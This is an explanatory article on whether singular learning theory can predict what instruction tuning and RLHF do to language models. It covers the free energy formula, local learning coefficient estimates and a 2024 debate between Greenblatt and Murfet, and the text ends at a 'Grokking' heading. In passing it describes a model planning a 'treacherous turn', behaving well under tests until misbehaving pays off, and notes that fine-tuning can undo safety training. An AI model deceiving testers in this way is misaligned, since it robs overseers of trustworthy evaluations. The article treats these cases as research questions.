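# Can singular learning theory predict what RLHF and instruction tuning do to a model?

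## Singular learning theory, instruction tuning and RLHF

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed it since the late 1990s. Neural networks are such models, and since about 2020 a small group of researchers has tried to use SLT to explain how these networks learn.

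Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to further train a language model that has learned to predict text, and developers use both to turn it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers to instructions. In RLHF, it generates its own answers, and a score fitted to human preferences rewards the better ones. Developers understand the effects of both methods poorly. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the question of what RLHF gives a model "still hard to answer". Supporters of singular learning theory hope that it will predict some of these effects, while sceptics doubt that it adds much to testing the trained model. The dispute is about one formula from the theory and whether it applies to the objectives used in fine-tuning.

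### Bayesian learning over parameters

A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written w for short. Ordinary training searches for one good w. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for every possible w and revises those probabilities as data arrive. It starts from a prior φ(w), and after n data points it holds the posterior

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n L(w)).

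Here L(w) is the training loss, which is the average over the data points of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model with weights w gave to each point. (All logarithms here are natural.) Because n multiplies the loss inside an exponential, small differences in loss have large effects when n is large. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss 0.01 lower than another. Its likelihood is about 2.7 times the other's after 100 data points and about 22,000 times the other's after 1,000.

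In textbook statistics, the posterior then narrows to a bell curve around the single best w. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the two conditions this result relies on. First, different parameters must give different probability distributions. Second, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters change, must be positive definite, meaning that moving the parameters in any direction changes the distribution to first order. Models that meet both conditions are regular. All others are singular, including neural networks and most models with layers or hidden variables.

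A neural network is singular because different weights can produce the same function. Many networks, for example, use ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work on SLT and deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, that this symmetry is rather boring because it exists everywhere in the parameter space. The theory depends more on how the freedom to change weights without changing the function differs between solutions. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without effect. A solution that leaves many units idle in this way has more of this freedom than one that needs every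 unit.

### Measuring complexity by volume

The theory measures this freedom by how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one nearby. Two simple losses illustrate this, w₁² + w₂² (the bowl) and w₁²w₂² (the cross). The bowl has a single minimum, at the origin, while the cross is at its minimum along both axes, because it is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The cross is also, up to a constant, the loss of about the smallest possible neural network, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero.

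For a small tolerance ε, we can measure the area of the region where the loss stays below ε. For the bowl, this region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. For the cross, inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, it is a four-armed region around the axes. In one quadrant, the strip where w₁ is below √ε has area √ε, and the area under the curve w₂ = √ε / w₁ from w₁ = √ε to 1 adds ½√ε log(1/ε). The four quadrants together have area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

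| Tolerance ε | Area for the bowl | Area for the cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, so does the bowl's area. The cross's area falls by a factor of 5.9 at the first step and 7.1 at the next, and this factor slowly approaches 10. So the bowl's area scales as ε¹, and the cross's area scales as ε^½ apart from the logarithmic factor.

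That power is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for any local minimum of the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameters near the minimum whose loss exceeds it by less than ε approaches

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, which is where its logarithm comes from. A lower LLC means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more parameters remain nearly as good, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

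When the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. In the interview, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss depends on only eight of them. Its LLC is 4, and it would be 5 if the loss depended on all ten. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, though it need not be a whole number for other losses. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves.

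"Simple" here means simple for a particular model, which need not match the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model that blends an easily described function with a random lookup table, so that the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the easy function an LLC of ½. A Bayesian learner with that model favours the lookup table. They suspect that in realistic networks a low LLC does go along with everyday simplicity, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. An argument that a language model is well behaved because its LLC is low therefore needs separate support for that link.

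### Watanabe's free energy formula

A Bayesian compares two kinds of solution by adding up the posterior weight in the region around each. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalised posterior weight, so the region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior.

The volume law gives a quick, informal derivation of its size. Let w₀ be the best point in the region. The factor exp(−n(L(w) − L(w₀))) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where it is well above. The region's weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks like n to the power −λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

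F ≈ nL + λ log n.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula to leading order. The full theorem also includes the term −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that does not grow with n. For a regular model with d parameters, λ equals d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

For a network with a billion parameters and a million data points, the older score's penalty of (d/2) log n is about 6.9 billion. To offset it, the network would have to lower the loss by about 6,900 per data point, which no network could do. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) points out that this argument against large networks contains a mathematical error, because the approximation behind the older score holds only for regular models. The correct coefficient, λ, can be far below d/2, so a huge network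 may still be a reasonable choice on Bayesian grounds.

For the theorem, Watanabe assumes independent data points and a technical condition that holds when the model can represent the true distribution exactly or when the model is regular. Otherwise, the condition fails in general. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. That doubt surely applies to human text, so for language models the formula is a well-motivated approximation whose accuracy needs checking.

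### When a simpler, worse solution wins

Suppose a model has two kinds of solution to the same task. The crude one has the higher loss and the lower LLC; the refined one has the lower loss and the higher LLC. Write ΔL for the gap in loss and Δλ for the gap in LLC, both taken as positive numbers. Subtracting one free energy from the other, the crude solution holds more of the posterior when

n ΔL < Δλ log n, or equivalently n / log n < Δλ / ΔL.

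The left side of the second inequality grows with n (for any n above 2.7), while the right side is fixed. With few data, the crude solution is preferred despite its worse fit. Above a critical n, the refined solution is always preferred, because the penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to n and the penalty for complexity only in proportion to log n. If one solution has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, no such switch occurs.

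If the refined solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the crude solution's and its LLC is 20 higher, the switch from crude to refined comes where n / log n = 2,000, at about 19,800 data points. At 1,000 data points, the crude solution's worse fit adds 10 units to its free energy relative to the refined one, while its simplicity subtracts 138. At 100,000, the worse fit adds 1,000 and the simplicity subtracts only 230. The switch is fairly abrupt. Near the critical point, about a thousand more data points move the odds from 100 to 1 for the crude solution to 100 to 1 for the refined one. The location of the switch is also sensitive to the inputs. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves it to about 42,600 data points.

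Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this process internal model selection, because the formula compares regions inside one model in the way statisticians usually compare separate models. They call the jump of the posterior from one region to another a Bayesian phase transition. They combine all the slower-growing terms into one number per region and treat it as a constant, but in the example above, a difference of 10 between the two constants shifts the switch by about 1,100 data points. Murfet acknowledged in the interview with Filan that, as far as the theory alone goes, the unknown terms could prevent the jump in a real system. Practical training also uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step-by-step search for low loss, and no theorem yet extends the formula from Bayesian learning to SGD.

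### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Researchers can't calculate the LLC of a large network analytically, so they estimate it by making small changes to the trained weights and measuring the average rise in loss. If the solution is simple, most of these changes barely raise the loss, so the average rise is small.

Lau and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Starting from the trained weights w₀, they draw samples from a distribution proportional to

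exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²),

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance from the starting point. The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step moves the weights a little downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w₀ and adds random noise. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) over the samples − L(w₀)).

For example, if n is 10,000 and the average rise in loss is 0.02, the standard setting of β described below gives an estimate of about 21.7.

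A loss that is a sum of squares shows why the recipe works. With this kind of noise and a weak pull towards w₀, each squared direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), whatever its curvature, and flat directions add nothing. Multiplying the total rise by nβ gives half the number of squared directions, which is the LLC.

The formula has three settings: the sample size n, the inverse temperature β and the localisation strength γ. Together, n and β control how far the samples stray, and their product also multiplies the result. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe, who proved that at this temperature the average of nL over the posterior matches the free energy in its two leading terms. The localisation strength γ keeps the samples near the solution of interest. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampled region should be large enough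 to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima. If γ is too large, the samples hardly move and the estimate is too low. If γ is too small, the samples may move to a different solution, and the estimate can even be negative if that solution has a lower loss.

LLC estimates can be checked against exact values in deep linear networks, which stack layers without any non-linear units between them. The estimates of Lau and colleagues tracked the true LLC in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks the true values are unknown, and the same researchers advise comparing estimates between models that share a context rather than reading them as absolute quantities. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports an indirect check for language models. The researchers compressed models from the open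 Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared how much compression each training checkpoint tolerated with its estimated LLC. Checkpoints with a higher LLC tolerated less. When the models were compressed by storing the weights at lower precision, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimator measures something real about large models, but it does not establish the scale of the numbers, which is needed to calculate a switching point.

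### Instruction tuning, reward models and RLHF

A freshly pretrained language model continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it may well respond with a list of similar questions about other countries. Instruction tuning trains it on pairs of an instruction x and a good answer y, with the loss

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words), so this is the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The one change in the formula is that it counts only the answers, because developers mask the prompts so that the model does not learn to predict what users will ask. Developers also use lower learning rates, which Lambert says are typically one to two orders of magnitude below those of pretraining.

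The next ingredient is a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. People find it easier to compare answers than to grade them, so annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model r(x, y) usually starts as a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it to minimise

−log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ),

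averaged over the comparisons, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 means that the reward model expects people to choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95 per cent. Only differences count. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, which makes the reward model a small example of a singular model in its own right.

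In the reinforcement learning stage the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average r(x, y) − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

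Here π is the model's current distribution over answers and π₀ is its distribution at the start of this stage. The KL divergence between them is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the model's own answers, and κ sets how heavily it is penalized. If the model could reach any distribution, the best one would be proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ). If one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 7 when κ = 1 and nearly 500 million when κ = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets the reward model's preferences overwhelm the probabilities in π₀.

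This solution closely resembles Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But it is a distribution over answers, whereas the posterior in SLT is a distribution over weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same answers.

A successful theory of RLHF would explain only part of how companies now turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Lambert describes current training recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in several recent models, a final stage that merges specialised versions of a model into one.

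### Why the two subjects might meet

Fine-tuning uses little data compared with the size of the model. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, and that the more recent and fully open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million. The largest Tülu 3 model has 405 billion parameters. Earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which Urdshals and colleagues cite, found that on one fine-tuning task, adjusting just 200 numbers was enough to reach 90 per cent of the performance achieved by fully fine-tuning a language model with 335 million parameters.

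A vast range of weights will fit any given fine-tuning set about equally well, but these solutions may disagree on other inputs. Suppose the set contains examples in which the assistant declines dangerous requests. A model could fit them by recognising danger, or by reacting to certain words that happen to occur in the dangerous prompts. The two rules lead to quite different behaviour in use, but if no example separates them, the loss can't either, so something else must determine which one the model learns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks his fellow mathematicians the general question: which of the many algorithms that fit the training data does training select?

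For Bayesian learners, SLT predicts that when two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one (the one with the lower LLC) are n to the power Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the gap between their LLCs. With 10,000 examples, a gap of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to 1. If something similar held for actual fine-tuning, one could estimate each candidate's LLC on the fine-tuning data and forecast which solution training would produce. The choice of data matters because the LLC depends on both the solution and the data distribution, so the same weights can have one LLC on web text and another on instructions.

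Watanabe's formula covers the losses for instruction tuning and for reward models, because both are averages of minus log-probabilities. It does not cover the RLHF objective, which is a reward minus a penalty. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the formula for reinforcement learning.

The starting point may be the more serious difficulty. Fine-tuning begins from pretrained weights and usually stays close to them. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior concentrated around those weights, which penalizes distant solutions. In the free energy formula, that penalty is one of the constant terms, which become less important only as the number of examples n grows. With 10,000 examples, log n is just 9.2, so a difference of 50 in the constants would cancel an LLC gap of more than 5. Having little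 data leaves fine-tuning more open to influences other than the data, but it also makes the formula's leading terms a less reliable guide to those influences. Predicting what instruction tuning will do therefore requires an estimate of each candidate solution's distance from the pretrained model, as well as its loss and its LLC.

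## The 2024 challenge to predict what fine-tuning does

In 2024, supporters and sceptics of SLT argued over whether it could make predictions of this kind on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. The argument began in the comments on Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), a primer published on 8 July. In the primer, a character called Alice asks how useful the theory is in practice, and her friend Bob answers with experiments on small networks, the largest of which was a language model with 3 million parameters.

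Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented that these examples did not persuade him that the theory was useful. Daniel Murfet defended it and, after several rounds, asked what would change Greenblatt's mind. He asked whether Greenblatt would be less sceptical if researchers used SLT to derive nontrivial statements about what instruction tuning and RLHF do to models, and experiments then confirmed them. Greenblatt replied that interesting predictions in some case would be "a large update" for him, as would a notable improvement in forecasting how models behave in use, even if it covered only a subset of cases.

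### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt's main complaint was that researchers could have answered every question in the published examples by testing the model. Bob's best example is the small language model, which learns abilities in a certain order. It learns which words tend to follow which, and later it learns to continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. LLC estimates during training helped to mark the boundaries between these stages, but anyone who wants to know when a model becomes good at something can save copies of it during training and test them. Greenblatt accepted that the theory had made some correct and nontrivial predictions, but he denied that this made it useful, because none of the examples resembled a situation in which testing is impossible. He also suspected that almost any measure of large changes inside the network would have detected the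 same moments.

This objection seems right about the experiments of the time, but it is weaker against the project, because a behavioural test needs a finished model and an input that triggers the behaviour. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), a podcast interview, Hoogland gave the example of detecting that a model is planning a treacherous turn. Such a model behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile, so it would pass the tests. Hoogland said only that he hoped to answer the question someday, with a better-developed theory.

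Greenblatt also doubted that the behaviours developers care about arrive in distinct transitions. He expected models to learn them across a large share of their parameters, through a huge number of small transitions that average out into something messier. If a model learns to be honest this way, there is no single switching point to calculate, because the free energy argument compares two well-separated kinds of solution. Murfet took the worry seriously, and his answer was to estimate the LLC for one part of a network, or on one kind of data, so that changes in different parts no longer blur together. That helps when a behaviour depends mostly on a part that someone can identify, but Greenblatt's point was that the important behaviours may not depend on any such part.

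### A rival account of sudden learning

Some of the evidence for stages comes from S-shaped loss curves, in which the loss stays level, drops quickly and then levels off again. Greenblatt preferred a non-Bayesian explanation, which is that some abilities work only when several components of the network are right at the same time. For example, an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, needs four matrices to be close to their targets. Improving one matrix barely lowers the loss while the other three are far off.

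Two weights are enough to produce the effect. Take the tiny network behind the cross-shaped loss described earlier, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and let the correct output now equal the input. Up to a constant, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁ at the rate w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(1 − w₁w₂), so each weight learns slowly while the other is small. If both start at the same value, their product q = w₁w₂ follows

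dq/dt = 2q(1 − q),

where t is training time. This is the equation of logistic growth, whose solution is an S-curve. The table compares it with a network that has a single weight w and the loss ½(1 − w)². All the weights start at 0.01.

| Training time t | Loss with one weight | Loss with two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.462 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.297 |
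| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

The single weight starts improving immediately. The pair makes almost no progress until t = 2 and most of its progress between t = 3 and t = 5. The product reaches one half at about t = log(1/w₀), where w₀ is the starting value of the weights. That is 4.6 here, and it would be 9.2 if the weights started at 0.0001. The calculation does not involve the number of data points, which determines where a switch occurs in Watanabe's formula. An experimenter could therefore distinguish between the two explanations by varying the starting weights and the amount of data independently.

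The rival account, multi-component learning, also has limits. In simulations with larger matrices, the plateau was clear when the target was a simple, rank-one matrix and vanished when the target was as complex as the matrix allowed. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, brought it back. So the shape of the curve depends on the optimiser as well as on how many components must work together. The two theories are also compatible, since multi-component learning describes how long gradient descent takes to find a solution and SLT describes which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Still, an S-shaped curve is poor evidence for SLT if two weights working together will produce one.

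### Murfet's reply

Murfet argued that many questions in alignment are about generalisation, and that in instruction tuning the question is how a model generalises from a relatively small number of demonstrations. He thought that discarding models that do badly on safety tests would not answer this question, because many different solutions could also pass those tests. Since the posterior favours the simpler of two equally good solutions, he saw the LLC as the natural quantity to investigate.

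On this view, the early experiments tested whether LLC estimates reflect anything real, so researchers picked cases they could check by other means. That is a fair defence of the choice of examples, but accepting it also means accepting Greenblatt's point that nobody had yet used LLC estimates to find out something important that other methods could not. Murfet himself said that the approach still had to prove its worth through results.

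He did have one prediction to offer. In lectures in mid-2023 he had used the free energy formula to argue that training should include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and their LLCs are 40 and 35. With 10,000 data points, the simpler one has a free energy about 46 lower. If training tends to reduce free energy, the network should drift towards the simpler solution even though the loss gives it no reason to move. Murfet reported one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. (He also linked the falling LLC to the idea that parts of a network become rigid as they mature.)

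This is better evidence than an S-shaped curve. Multi-component learning explains why a loss plateau ends but gives no reason to expect a network to become simpler during one. Murfet conceded that the Hessian trace, a simpler measure that adds up the curvatures of the loss, might detect some of these stages, but it seemed to miss one of the two in the regression transformers. However, the prediction did not specify when a stage would occur, how large it would be or what kind of network would show it, so a training run without one would have been little evidence against the theory.

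Murfet's last argument was that an experiment confirming a fundamental theory supports far more conclusions than an experiment without one, and that machine learning is full of one-off results with explanations that led to no further progress. Most scientists would probably accept the principle. But confirming the theory in a small network trained from scratch supports a claim about fine-tuning only if the same approximations hold when training starts from a pretrained model.

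### The position paper

A few months later, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-authored by Murfet, made the fullest case for the theory. It argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour. Instruction tuning, RLHF and related methods all work by changing the data that the model effectively learns from. Developers choose the data and hope that it produces the right structure. According to the paper, tests alone therefore cannot give assurance that a model is safe.

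The paper then applies the free energy formula to alignment. One region of parameters holds a complex solution that behaves as intended, and another holds a simple shortcut that complies on most of the training data. Even if the specification is perfect, so that the intended solution has the lowest loss, the posterior may put more probability on the shortcut when the amount of data is finite.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut fails on one training example in 1,000, and then assigns the correct answer about 1/150 of the probability that the intended solution does. The loss gap is then about 0.005. If the intended solution's LLC is 20 higher, the theory predicts the intended solution only above about 42,600 examples. That is more than three times the size of InstructGPT's instruction-tuning set and far below the million examples of Tülu 3. If the shortcut fails on only one example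 in 100,000, the threshold rises to about 6.3 million, more than either set contains. On this argument, fine-tuning is most likely to get rare cases wrong.

Nobody knows whether an LLC gap of 20 is realistic, or even whether the intended behaviour is the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the intended behaviour is more complex because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases. But pretraining data already includes a great deal of text about those rules, so a small adjustment might be enough to make the model follow them. The paper's derivation does not address this possibility, since its suggested prior is the kind of random distribution used to start training from scratch. The derivation also assumes that the lower-order terms for the two solutions cancel, which is doubtful when one solution lies closer to the pretrained weights than the other.

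Dmitry Vaintrob makes a related objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. For a fixed network, the formula becomes exact as the number of data points grows without limit, but networks have so many dimensions that its error at any realistic amount of data could be enormous. The formula also relies on exact flatness. If moving one weight by 1 raises the loss by a millionth, then with 10,000 data points it changes the log of the posterior by just 0.01. That direction is flat for practical purposes, but it still contributes in full to the exact LLC.

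The paper's evidence about fine-tuning is indirect. Other researchers had found that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer that current methods create shallow, easily disrupted structures. The inference is plausible, but it explains an already known result, and they don't quantify "shallow". They describe reinforcement learning as a further challenge because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from, so the data points are no longer independent.

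They also use a comparison to steam engines to answer the view that empirical methods will be enough. In their comparison, engineers improved steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to require thermodynamics. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) tells the story in more detail. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and the deeper theory followed decades later. This history also partly supports Greenblatt, because the committee's remedies were empirical and engineers could use them without waiting for the theory.

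### Four criteria for a nontrivial prediction

Murfet and Greenblatt never defined "nontrivial" or "interesting", but their disagreements suggest what a prediction would need in order to meet the challenge.

1. Someone stated it before the result was known. The theory has enough adjustable parts (the constants, the choice of regions, the settings of the LLC estimator) to accommodate many results afterwards. A dated public statement is best. When a paper presents a prediction and its confirmation together, readers can't tell how many other predictions failed.
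2. It could have failed. "RLHF will change the LLC" is too weak, because almost any training changes it a little. A prediction should give at least a direction that could have turned out wrong, and preferably a size or a switching point.
3. It did better than simpler measures or theories. The competitors include the training loss, the Hessian trace, multi-component learning and direct tests of behaviour. A prediction can beat a direct test by being available earlier, for instance before training finishes, or by covering situations that testers cannot reproduce.
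4. It concerned a language model that researchers really fine-tuned. Success in a toy network makes the theory more credible without showing that its approximations survive a pretrained starting point. Fitting a reward model counts, because a reward model usually starts as a language model.

The third is probably the hardest to meet, because the competition includes more than crude measures. One competitor is mean-field theory, an approach from physics that replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect. Vaintrob credits it with exact predictions of how small networks suddenly learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face).

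Murfet made his prediction about flat stages before the experiments, which counts in its favor. But it could have failed only in a weak sense, and it beat the Hessian trace in at most one of three stages. None of the networks was a fine-tuned language model. The prediction therefore supports the theory but does not answer the question Murfet put to Greenblatt.

Hoogland's description of the research method fits these criteria. He and his colleagues model training as idealised Bayesian learning, derive predictions from that model and check them on networks trained with SGD. Timaeus, where he works on applying SLT to AI safety, acknowledged in a February 2025 progress report that correct predictions about toy models were not enough to make a difference. It planned to measure how robust alignment training is and to predict how easily malicious fine-tuning can undo it. It hoped to demonstrate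 concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

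## How well the theory's numbers hold in small networks

The free energy formula can forecast the result of fine-tuning only if, in ordinary training, LLC estimates are accurate enough to put into it and SGD ends up in roughly the regions that the Bayesian posterior favours. Nobody has proved either condition for realistic networks. In experiments on small networks, LLC estimates have ranked solutions fairly well, but there is little support for using their values in calculations.

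### Stages in a small language model

The language model that Greenblatt and Murfet argued about is a two-layer transformer from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers estimated its LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. They looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each of the five resulting stages.

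| Training steps | What the model learned | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Rose |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Rose |
| 6,500–8,500 | To look back at the previous token, with certain attention heads | Fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue a repeated passage | Rose |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find | Noisy |

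The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, so they are not an accident of one run. It is harder to judge how closely they correspond to real changes in the model. The stage boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as level. The researchers also chose the stages first and then searched for matching changes, with many measures to choose from.

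The LLC falls in the third stage, whereas the usual switch from a crude to a refined solution raises it. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, as Murfet had argued, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical explanation an open problem. They do not know what became simpler inside the language model.

The second experiment used a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Its LLC fell between training steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters. The model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. A model can therefore become less robust as its LLC falls, which is a problem for using a low LLC as a sign of safety.

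Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian trace and the largest curvature for the regression transformer, but these measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. They did not report this comparison for the language model, so the best evidence that the LLC detects more than simpler measures comes from synthetic data.

### Checking the estimates against known answers

Deep linear networks offer a stricter test because their LLCs are known. But Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates only with the lowest LLC that any optimal weights could have, which is a lower bound for the weights they tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, instead generated weights whose own LLC they knew. They tested five samplers, including SGLD and two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

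Every sampler's estimates were accurate on average at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking solutions, usually giving a higher estimate to the one with the higher true LLC.

The errors also depended on the kind of solution. SGLD's estimates were too low for the simplest solutions and accurate for more typical ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high for the typical ones. Both errors would tend to exaggerate the gap between simple and complex solutions, which matters for fine-tuning because the switching point depends on that gap.

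No theorem explains why these samplers work. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, typically a linear rate. In a two-layer linear network, the loss is a fourth-degree polynomial, so its gradient grows like the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result that the basic Langevin algorithm diverges under such growth. In practice, the samplers stay near their starting point and return useful numbers. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on a four-layer language model, where the true LLC is unknown, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate estimates with no warning sign, while the best adaptive sampler failed visibly when its step size was too large.

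Even a perfect sampler would give answers that depend on its settings. Suppose that moving one weight by w raises the loss by aw², where a measures how steep this direction is. Averaging over the sampling distribution given earlier, the direction adds

nβa / (2nβa + γ)

to the estimate. Its exact contribution to the LLC is ½, however small a is. The estimate comes close to ½ only when 2nβa is much larger than the localisation strength γ.

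For the same task, addition modulo 53, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) set nβ to 30 in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an nβ of 2. Both studies set γ to 5.

| Steepness a | Contribution when nβ = 30 | Contribution when nβ = 2 | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
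| 1 | 0.462 | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

An estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) counts steep directions in the loss almost fully and gentle ones hardly at all, and the cutoff between them depends on the settings. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues based the temperature on the batch size of 100, which makes nβ about 22. With a million data points, Watanabe's setting would make it about 72,000. They used the smaller value because a large nβ requires tiny steps, which make the sampler explore too slowly. But this means they measured the LLC at a much coarser resolution than the theorem assumes.

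Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found the same problem with polynomials. A polynomial model is regular, so its LLC should be half the number of coefficients, but his estimates were lower, especially when he restricted the inputs to a narrow range. He suggested that different coefficients might give the same function on that range, but this is impossible because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. A better explanation is that high powers of small numbers are close to zero. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, if the coefficient of x²⁰ changes by 1, the mean squared change in output is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small for any practical sampler to detect.

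His estimates were better for two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The theory gives an LLC of 100r − 0.5r², and the curve he fitted to his estimates contained the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². The curve had the right shape, but these coefficients were 13 to 14 per cent too low.

For larger language models, the main check is the compression experiment of Urdshals and colleagues. They reduced the number of values that each weight could take until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of values at that point was linearly related to the LLC, with an R² of 0.98. However, the fits left out some checkpoints. The LLC also rose steadily during training, so any other quantity that grew during training would also have correlated with how hard the model was to compress.

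Urdshals and colleagues also derive that, for a model with d parameters and a small loss tolerance ε, the bits needed per weight are roughly

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

At their tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm equals 1. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, but a weight that can take two values needs a whole bit. This mismatch does not refute the formula, which leaves out constants and holds only as ε shrinks. But it shows why the experiment does not settle the scale of the estimates, and the researchers expect a gap between estimated and true LLCs.

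### Grokking

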